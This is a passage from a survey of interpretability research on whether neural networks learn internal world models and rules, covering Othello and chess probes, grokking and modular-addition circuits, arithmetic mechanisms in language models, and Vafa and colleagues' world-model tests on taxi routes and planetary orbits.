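The total probability that the network gave to illegal moves was low early in the game but rose to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because they counted only the network's top choice, which will usually be legal when legal moves have 93% of the probability. Choosing move 58 at random according to the network's probabilities would produce an illegal move about once in 14 tries. Nanda and colleagues also found that probes read the board less accurately late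 in the game.

Cao and colleagues then found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds of violation apart. The training games contained no illegal moves, so the network did not learn this distinction from examples of them.

They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and compares the shifts before and after a move. After an illegal move, the shifts tend to be smaller than usual. The detector scored a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder. Guessing would give 50%. The detector is therefore weak, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the activity it measures affects the network's moves.

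### Chess against a hostile opponent

Chess is harder to track than Othello because the pieces move between squares and each kind moves differently. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the most data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. If errors were independent, a network with the higher rate would make 70 legal moves in a row in nearly 99% of games.

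The researchers then had the networks play black against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. They counted the games in which the network made an illegal move. For comparison, they also used an opponent that chose legal moves at random.

| Training games | Start of the test game | Random opponent | Hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | From a training game | 67% | 97% |
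| 16 million human games | From a training game | 11% | 38–39% |
| 16 million human games | 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

A sound network would always reply with a legal move, and none of the 24 networks was sound. A program that searches for mistakes will find some in any imperfect player, so its success doesn't show that the networks had no model of the board. The results against the random opponent are harder to reconcile with such a model, since that opponent wasn't searching for mistakes.

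The networks trained on human games initially looked more reliable, mainly because they steered play towards familiar positions, and random opening moves removed much of that advantage. People rarely make terrible moves, so records of their games give a network little evidence about whether an unplayed move is illegal or just bad. In Othello, Li and colleagues' network trained on championship games ranked an illegal move first 5.17% of the time, although it also had far fewer games to learn from. Vafa and colleagues found that such a network can respond differently to the same board depending on the moves that led to it.

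Balogh and Jelasity also found little sign that the chess networks used the board that probes could read from their activations. They tried an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible, and it caused far fewer illegal moves than the hostile opponent. When it did cause one, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the activations contained enough information to rule it out. This happened more than 80% of the time for the networks with the most training data. Training a network to report the board as well as the next move barely helped.

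They conclude that the board representation has no causal role in most of these networks. This may go too far, because their probes read the last layer, where a network has nearly finished choosing its move. The representation could have affected that choice in earlier layers. The successful Othello edits changed several layers, starting at or before the middle of the network. A similar test on these chess networks would be more informative. Still, the result shows that even in a board game, an accurate probe is weak evidence that a network uses the information the probe reads.

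### From games to language

The Othello experiments show that next-token prediction can produce an internal model that a network uses. This refutes the claim that language models have no model of the world, if that claim rests only on the training objective. The result isn't limited to one small network, since Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and found that they also learned the layout of the board.

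But those models learned from lists of Othello moves, so the experiment shows what such networks can learn from that kind of data, not what they have learned about other subjects from ordinary text. A list of moves completely determines the position, so researchers can calculate the right answer for every square. They can't do the same for a newspaper article, because it leaves out most of the situation it describes and researchers have not agreed on what a good model of that situation should contain.

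The Othello network also had 25 million parameters for one simple game. Lin and colleagues point out that it may have been large enough to store many local rules, while a smaller network might have had to learn a more compact method. A language model must divide its capacity among a huge number of subjects. This could push it towards general methods, but it could also leave it with no model of subjects that seldom come up.

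Trivial cases are also harder to exclude in language. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' activations. Word counts already contain some of this information, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think more work is needed to show that the models had learned it.

They expect general-purpose systems to have at most local models, which explain the output only for some inputs. Their example is a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on English descriptions of actions in a small, artificial setting. The resulting state of that setting could be predicted from the model's activations with accuracy better than chance but far from perfect. Nobody has shown that the same representation had any effect when the model processed other text.

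*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recommends asking which mechanisms handle a particular task rather than judging a whole language model at once. The Othello network supports this advice, since it combines a model of the board with hundreds of local rules and some late-game shortcuts, even though it plays only one game. A language model might likewise track the pieces in a chess opening but lose track of them twenty moves later, or track them throughout but choose its move without using their positions.

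## Whether networks calculate by a rule or by many shortcuts

The Othello network relies on hundreds of local rules, which a critic could call a collection of shortcuts. Arithmetic is a better test of whether a network uses a rule or shortcuts, because one short, well-known rule gives every answer. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks add. They have also made progress with language models, but they describe their findings there in very different ways.

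### Grokking

Beckmann and Queloz recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the first clue came by accident, when a researcher went on holiday without stopping a training run. The researcher discovered that a network that seems only to have memorised its examples can suddenly start getting new ones right. This effect is called grokking, after a word Robert Heinlein invented for deep understanding.

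In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer. It learned addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again from zero after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

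The delay occurred only when examples were scarce. When the researchers trained the networks on enough sums, the errors on those sums and on new ones fell together. Grokking also required some pressure towards smaller parameters, without which the networks never got past memorising. The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that only those that help to reduce the error stay large.

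### Adding angles

The network used the same method that people use when they read a clock. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 o'clock is at 210 degrees and eight hours is a turn of 240 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

A network has no dial to turn, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. Let w be the angle for one step, here 30 degrees. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the angle of the sum:

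cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 7 and 8, the first line is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

The network must also turn the angle back into a number. It does this by giving each candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle in brackets is then a whole number of turns.

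| Candidate answer to 7 + 8 | Angle left over | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0° | 1 |
| 2 or 4 | 30° either way | 0.87 |
| 6 or 12 | 90° either way | 0 |
| 9 | 180° | −1 |

With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbours are about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five dials. On one dial, each number is 14 places further round than the last, and on the others the steps are 35, 41, 42 and 52 places. If the five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

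Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five dials made the predictions much worse. When they kept the five dials and removed everything else, the error fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions worse. Most of the network's neurons also varied with the input in the pattern expected from a single dial.

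This is a general rule, which is why Beckmann and Queloz credit the network with principled understanding. The same few steps produce all 12,769 answers, including the 70% that the network never saw in training. But the rule covers only 113 numbers, and the network can't be tested on larger ones because it has no tokens for them.

### The jump and what came before it

The researchers then looked for the dials in earlier snapshots of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums without using the dials. Over the next 8,000, its accuracy hardly changed, but it gradually came to rely on them. Removing the dials from the output damaged its answers to the training sums more and more, even though it had earlier produced those answers from memory. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in the final stage, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

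The network had improved steadily for thousands of passes before its accuracy suddenly jumped, but no test score had shown this progress. Somebody testing the network at pass 9,000 would have wrongly concluded that it had learned only its examples.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay favours whichever does the task with smaller parameters. The memorising circuit needs larger parameters as the number of examples grows, but the dials of the generalising circuit do not. Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on a small enough set of examples, and they then observed it. The survey adds that grokking also occurs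 outside mathematical tasks like these.

### The clock and the pizza

Another network may learn a different method from the same sums. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers of varying design on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. A version whose attention did not depend on the input learned a different method. The Clock requires multiplying cosines and sines together, which attention makes easy.

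The second network also arranges the numbers in a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour dial, the halfway point between 7 and 8 lies just inside the rim, at 225 degrees. The halfway point between 12 and 3 lies at 45 degrees, on the same line through the centre. The same is true of every pair of hours that adds up to 3. Each possible answer therefore has its own line, and the network has to find the line nearest to the halfway point. The regions around these lines look like slices, so the researchers named the method the Pizza. Its scores are

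score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the halfway point to the centre of the dial. For 7 and 8 it is 0.97, but for 5 and 10, which also make 3, it is only 0.26. When the two numbers are directly opposite, the distance is zero, so 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

The Pizza network made the errors this predicts. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores on each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

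Each circle in this network works for only some pairs of numbers, so on its own it is a heuristic, but together the circles work for almost all pairs. A network can therefore carry out a general method by combining several unreliable copies of it.

The two methods could be the same at an abstract level and still differ in every step that a person would write down. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 4 and 2 when divided by 3 is 5. In a Pizza network from the earlier study, one group of neurons gives high scores to roughly every fourth number, and other groups give high scores to numbers with other spacings. The answer is the number that scores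 high in every group.

### Many small rules

Training is more likely to produce a neat method for sums in a network that sees only sums than in a language model, which sees them scattered through ordinary text and needs most of its parameters for other things. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters, without training them further on arithmetic. It concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

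A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the middle and later layers then raise the scores of particular answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. If one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 120 to 165, and a third favours answers that end in 8, the only number that all three favour is 158.

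The researchers sorted the most important neurons into types by the pattern each responded to, and could classify 91% of them. To check that the types mattered, they switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums that matched the type's pattern, and generally by less on other sums. The sums the models got wrong had slightly more heuristics on average than those they got right, though the researchers had expected them to have too few. The heuristics for the wrong sums raised the score of the right answer by less.

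In training snapshots of one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics also built up gradually, and they already accounted for most of the correct answers in the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced another mechanism or were being replaced by one, so they saw nothing like grokking.

### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied much the same models and found something close to the Clock. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activations for a number combine its position on a line, which grows with its size, with its positions on four dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and any one dial together make a helix.

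Here is how the dials would add 36 and 59:

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or very close |

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model an addition problem and replaced its activations for the first number with those for a different number. This raised the score of the correct answer for the new number. When they used a point on the fitted helix instead of the real activations, the score rose 86% as much at the best layer. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the fitted helix had only about two-thirds of the effect of the real activations,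 so these models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices together at the end of the prompt, a few layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence for the Clock. But GPT-J got only about 80% of these sums right, so if it uses the Clock, it does so imperfectly.

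### What the model says about 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the same two numbers. One path estimates the size of the answer while a parallel path works out its last digit exactly, and no step corresponds to carrying a 1. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, say, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

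However, when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do it internally without such guidance. This explanation is plausible. The mismatch is another case in which a model's written steps don't reflect its computation, but it isn't evidence that the model can't add.

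Anthropic's tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be artifacts of the tools. The two paths would fit the helix quite well, with the dial for ten numbers supplying the last digit and the line supplying the size, but they would also fit a bag of heuristics.

### Do these findings conflict?

The two academic teams probably described the same mechanism at different levels. Differences between models are a less likely explanation, because the teams studied two of the same models and close versions of a third. A neuron that favours even answers is a heuristic in one account and part of the two-number dial in the other. Similarly, a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could be part of a system that represents size.

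Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found strong evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons in one layer that carry out much of the addition. The neurons fall into groups, each tied to one dial. Within a group, each neuron pushes the activations in its own direction, by an amount that depends on the two numbers, and the pushes combine to point at the right place on the dial. Individually, the neurons resemble the heuristics in the earlier study. For example, one responds only when both numbers are even. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for the odd–even dial, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. We would expect this if the larger dials give the approximate answer and the smallest one separates 94 from 95.

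Switching off all 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping these neurons and switching off all the others in that layer left accuracy at 86%. Most of the extra errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers had probably missed some neurons that handle size.

The same neurons also add when the question isn't obviously about numbers. To find the month six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the relevant activations from the question about August into an unrelated sum, which made the model answer 14. Copying them from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. Llama also arranges the months in a circle, which is easy to find, but it doesn't use the circle to do the addition.

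Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence of how a model adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that these patterns occur in number representations across language models, but that only some combinations of data, model design and training arrange them so that a linear probe can separate numbers by their remainders.

Nikankin and colleagues think that periodic features are only part of a more complicated mechanism, and later work doesn't rule this out. Feucht and colleagues had to turn the dials up to ten times their usual strength to steer the model's answers with the dials alone, which suggests that other parts of the model were counteracting them. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The evidence for a single method is strong for adding small numbers but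 much weaker for arithmetic as a whole.

The dials also can't distinguish numbers that differ by 100, because each of the periods that Feucht and colleagues found divides evenly into 100. For example, 14 and 114 are in the same place on every dial. When the researchers copied activations from the August question into a sum, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose, and 114 was sometimes more probable. The rule that children learn doesn't have this limit, because it treats every column the same way.

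Whether a network learns to work column by column may depend on how it receives numbers. In the models above, each of these numbers was a single token, so there were no separate digits to line up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that receive one digit at a time might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* found that in models trained on addition from scratch, how numbers were split into tokens determined whether periodic patterns appeared. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), researchers trained a small transformer to add whole numbers with several digits and verified its whole method. When they inserted it into a larger network and trained the larger network to subtract as well, that network reused much of the addition circuitry.

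### Variables

A rule for adding applies to any two numbers, whether they are written out or represented by variables, as in algebra and computer programs. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a small transformer uses the same circuit for addition in both cases. Just before the final stage of the computation, the activations for a sum of two variables closely resembled those for the same sum written with numbers. One part of the network looks up the values of variables, and another part adds the numbers, whether or not they had to be looked up.

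Even fetching a value can be hard. Suppose a program contains the lines a = 4, b = 7, c = a and d = c, and a network has to give the value of d. The answer is 4, but finding it means following a chain of assignments and ignoring b. A network could often guess right from superficial cues, such as which values appear near the top. In a 2025 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Y. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on programs of this kind. It relied on shortcuts early in training and later acquired a general mechanism for looking up variables. The network uses parts of its activations as a memory with addresses, where it stores a value and retrieves it when a later line refers to it.

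Philosophers have long doubted that neural networks could bind values to variables, because this basic operation of ordinary computer programs is not built into networks. The experiment shows that a network can learn it through training. But the network was small and its data artificial, and the result doesn't show how often large language models track variables in this way.

### One cause or many

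This section has so far relied on the words "rule" and "shortcut" without defining them. The philosopher Martin Davies offered a definition in his 1990 account of what it means to know a rule tacitly, without being able to state it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models.

Davies placed tacit knowledge of a rule between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system knows a rule explicitly if the rule is written down inside it and the system consults it. A system merely conforms to a rule if it gives the answers the rule would give, which a lookup table can do. Tacit knowledge requires that answers that follow a common pattern also have a common cause, which Davies describes as "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them.

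An intervention can distinguish tacit knowledge of a rule from mere conformity to it. If a network's answers about Paris depend on a common cause, changing that cause should change all of them, whereas changing one entry in a table with a separate entry for every reply should change only that reply.

Budding's own example is a study in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then answered consistently with the edit when they reworded the question, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. The edits didn't always carry over, however. Other researchers also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

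Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions. A network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw nothing common to all inputs about coffee that could set off the same process. Budding replies that the activations need only be similar. This seems right if the similar activations do lead to the same process, which researchers can test with an intervention.

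By this criterion, the network that learned addition modulo 113 clearly came to know the rule tacitly. Early in training, it stored its answers separately and conformed to the rule only on the sums it had seen. By the end, it used the same five dials for every answer, and damaging any of them made its answers worse overall. Most of this change happened while its test scores were flat.

Whether a language model has tacit knowledge depends on which pattern we ask about. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is a common cause of many answers, so even a single heuristic is more than an entry in a lookup table. But it explains only why those answers are of similar size, not what they have in common as differences. Many such neurons together could amount to tacit knowledge of many small regularities, but not of subtraction. The 28 neurons in Llama come closer to tacit knowledge of addition,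 because they act together on sums of numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and removing them makes the model worse at all four.

A system can also meet Davies's criterion for having a rule when its answer is wrong. Llama often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took the activations from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly and copied them into an ordinary addition problem. Llama then gave the correct total, which for the October question is 30 (10 + 20), in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had done the addition but failed to convert the total into a month, such as 30 into June.

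## Whether accurate prediction shows that the underlying structure was learned

Researchers found the Othello board and the dials for addition by studying activations, which is slow. A quicker argument for internal models, based only on performance, is that a network that almost never predicts wrongly must have learned the structure behind its data.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show how this argument can fail. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The program keeps no record of the board, but it would get a nearly perfect score on a test that checks only whether the next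 move is legal.

Exact prediction would be enough to show that a network had learned the underlying structure. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the rules completely if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. Real networks only come close to this, and a network can predict legal next moves almost perfectly while still being far from the true structure. For example, two Connect Four boards can allow the same moves until a column fills up on one of them. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that is legal on only one of them is four moves long, while nearly 10²⁸ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

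### The same-state test

A better test has to look further ahead. The one that Vafa and colleagues designed relies on the idea of a state, which is everything about the past that affects what can legally happen next. Imagine a tiny town where three two-way streets join four junctions in the shape of a U:

| Junction | Position | Legal turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | Top left | South |
| B | Bottom left | North, east |
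| C | Bottom right | North, west |
| D | Top right | South |

A network that tracked only whether it was at the top or bottom of town could go north and south forever without making an illegal turn. It would score 100% on a next-turn test without tracking whether it was on the east or west side.

This network would fail the same-state test. Histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. A driver who starts at B can return there by going north and then south, or east and then west. If the network allows "east, north" after only one of these trips, it is treating one junction as two. Histories that lead to different states should also allow different continuations. A and D both allow only "south" as the next turn, but "south, east" is legal from A and illegal from D. A network that accepts "south, east" from both, or rejects it from both, does not distinguish A from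 D.

In symbols, let q(s) be the state after a history s, and L(s) the set of continuations that the network allows after it. If the network has learned the map, then

L(s₁) = L(s₂) exactly when q(s₁) = q(s₂)

Networks seldom give any turn a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every step in it a probability above 1%.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

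Vafa and colleagues applied the test to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions. They used records of taxi trips to generate routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random ones, without giving either network the map.

They also tested the networks with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

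| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe identifies the current junction | 91% | 99% |
| Same state, same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Recognises continuations that separate two states | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each step | 69% | 99% |
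| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible, even though it had never seen those pairs of places together. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, it succeeded on about two routes in three. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and at that length roughly two routes in three would have no detour, so the network apparently failed on most routes with at least one.

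This result has held up. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a new network on the shortest routes. Without detours, 99.3% of its routes were valid, but with a 1% chance of a detour, only 69% were. It scored 11% on a measure of whether it treated the same state alike. They then trained networks to predict several turns ahead and to keep their activations consistent with those predictions. The best of these reached only 73% valid routes with detours and 14% on the same-state measure.

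Some of the other scores make the networks look worse than they are. The researchers tested whether two histories allowed the same continuations by sampling 30 continuations after one history. The network failed the test if it gave any step in them a probability below 1% after the other history. If the continuations averaged 25 steps, a network that was inconsistent on one step in a thousand would fail about half of these tests. The 50% score of the network trained on random routes is therefore compatible with a fairly good map.

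The 20% score for recognising continuations is also partly due to the training. A network that has learned to take the shortest route gives almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it would reject many legal continuations even if it had a perfect map. The detour test avoids this problem because any legal route to the destination counts. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes from this line of work that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions.

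### The impossible map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from each network's routes. Their program followed 6,400 routes and drew a real street wherever a turn was legal. Where a route included an illegal turn, the program added a made-up street, chosen to make as much of the rest of the route legal as possible. Even the map for the network trained on random routes had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

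This map reflects the network's mistakes, and the network need not contain anything like it. The routes ran between random points in Manhattan, and about 20% of them were invalid, far more than in the ordinary test. To check whether occasional slips could explain the map, the researchers changed a direction at random in the same share of correct routes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network wasn't just making occasional random errors while following a correct map. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the network had a correct map and lost track of its position, which would also produce turns that are legal somewhere else.

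### Random games and championship games

The same contrast appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from the original study, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, the network trained on random games allowed the same continuations 98% of the time, while the one trained on championship games almost never did.

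A network trained on championship games could fail this measure for good reasons. It learns to predict strong players' moves, and the order of the opening moves may reveal something about the players. It should also give very low probability to moves that are legal but terrible. Neither reason applies to the detour test, in which the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, but the championship network completed only 5%. Cao and colleagues think the championship network has probably memorised statistical regularities of its training games.

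Random data seem to help because they expose a network to unusual positions, where a bad method leads to errors that training can correct. The amount of data could also explain the difference, since the random sets were much larger in both Othello and the taxi study. For taxi routes, at least, variety seems to matter more than amount. Vafa and colleagues trained a third taxi network on shortest routes with simulated traffic. This network was much larger than the first and had more than ten times as many routes, yet it did no better with detours.

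Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks for the same weakness by playing an adversarial opponent against them, and their results don't depend on a threshold for which continuations count as allowed.

### What a network extrapolates to

These tests measure how well a network does the task it was trained on, but scientists also expect a model of the world to help them answer new questions from little data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps in limited data in one way rather than another.

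The probe works by giving a trained network a new task in which the right answer depends only on the state. In the U-shaped town, researchers could label each junction 0 or 1 at random, then fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a few routes and the labels of the junctions where they end. They would then ask it to label other routes. If the network had learned to think of routes in terms of junctions, it would give the same label to any two routes that end at the same one. The researchers repeat this with many random labellings and measure two tendencies:

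respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = P(different answer | different states)

They need both measures because a network that always answered 0 would do perfectly on the first.

Their main example comes from astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

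F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

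In a larger experiment, they used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the network's forces in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, they ran the software on forces from a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar examples. The software then recovered Newton's law all five times.

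The experiment shows that the network couldn't readily produce Newtonian forces. The strange formulas don't show that it contained five laws of gravity, because formula-fitting software will find some formula for almost any numbers, and when the predictions are bad, the formula mostly describes their errors.

The force is also an imperfect test of what the network learned. It depends on the planet's mass, but light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a star, so a network needs little information about mass to predict orbits. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also got similar results from a network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body's motion depends noticeably on the other's mass.

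### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu objects in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a network that fails to learn Newton's model may still have learned a different one. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. When a network has only one task, many different models may perform that task equally well.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first looked for the cause of the failure in the original network, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any others. Even after training, a linear probe on the network's representations of these tokens accounted for only 86% of the variation in position. The researchers argue that without accurate distances, the network could not compute an inverse-square force. But its predictions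 were extremely accurate, so it must have had good information about position in some form, perhaps one that a linear probe can't recover.

They then trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers. What these networks represented depended on how many earlier positions they received. With 100, a linear probe could recover the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The networks that received 100 positions also predicted later positions more accurately.

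This is good evidence that a network can predict orbits with a model like Kepler's. It doesn't show that the original network had one, since the ellipses came from new networks with a different kind of input. Liu and colleagues also used only probes, so they haven't shown that the networks used the information the probes decoded.

The Newtonian result is less impressive for another reason. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

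rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration, or force divided by mass. The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has little left to work out except the force. The force is then roughly a weighted sum of the input and the output, which is close to the trivial cases that the formal definition of an internal model excludes.

A Keplerian model is still a model, but like the orrery on Andreas's scale, it can't show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Liu suggests training networks on more varied systems, including chaotic ones where fitting a curve doesn't work. If the tasks share only the force law, learning that law becomes a better way to predict.

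### Having a model and transferring it

Another objection is that fine-tuning a network tests whether it can apply its knowledge to a new task, not whether it has the knowledge. Results from Othello support this objection. In the 2025 study, a transformer that had learned to make legal moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this test, learning Othello had not given the network any tendency to rely on the board. But when other researchers edited the representation of the board inside similar networks, the networks' moves changed as expected. A network can therefore probably have a model of the board, use it to choose moves and still fail the test.

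The probe's task is also rather unnatural, because it gives each board a random label. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to produce similar outputs for boards that differ by only a few discs, which lowers its score for distinguishing them. The same transformer did much better on more meaningful tasks. When it was trained to predict which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network trained from scratch, so it had clearly learned something about the board that it could use for a new task.

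Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks relied instead on which moves were legal, tending to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves. Getting the legal moves right is close to what next-move training rewards.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes a demanding standard, that a system should "have a world model to adapt to any possible task". A network that passes the probe comes closer to this standard than one that only predicts well. Failing the probe is weaker evidence that the network has no model, since it might have one that is specific to the task for which it was learned.

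### Do the results apply to large models?

Most of these networks were small by current standards and were trained on only one kind of data. A language model learns from many kinds of text, including physics textbooks, and might form more general internal models. Both studies included some tests of language models, and the results were not much better.

The 2024 study used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the answer. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether five statements were consistent with each clue. Its answers for the two clues matched on all five statements only 21% of the time, which is what we'd expect if they matched on about 73% of individual statements. Even 73% is poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements, so the strictness of the test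 doesn't explain the result.

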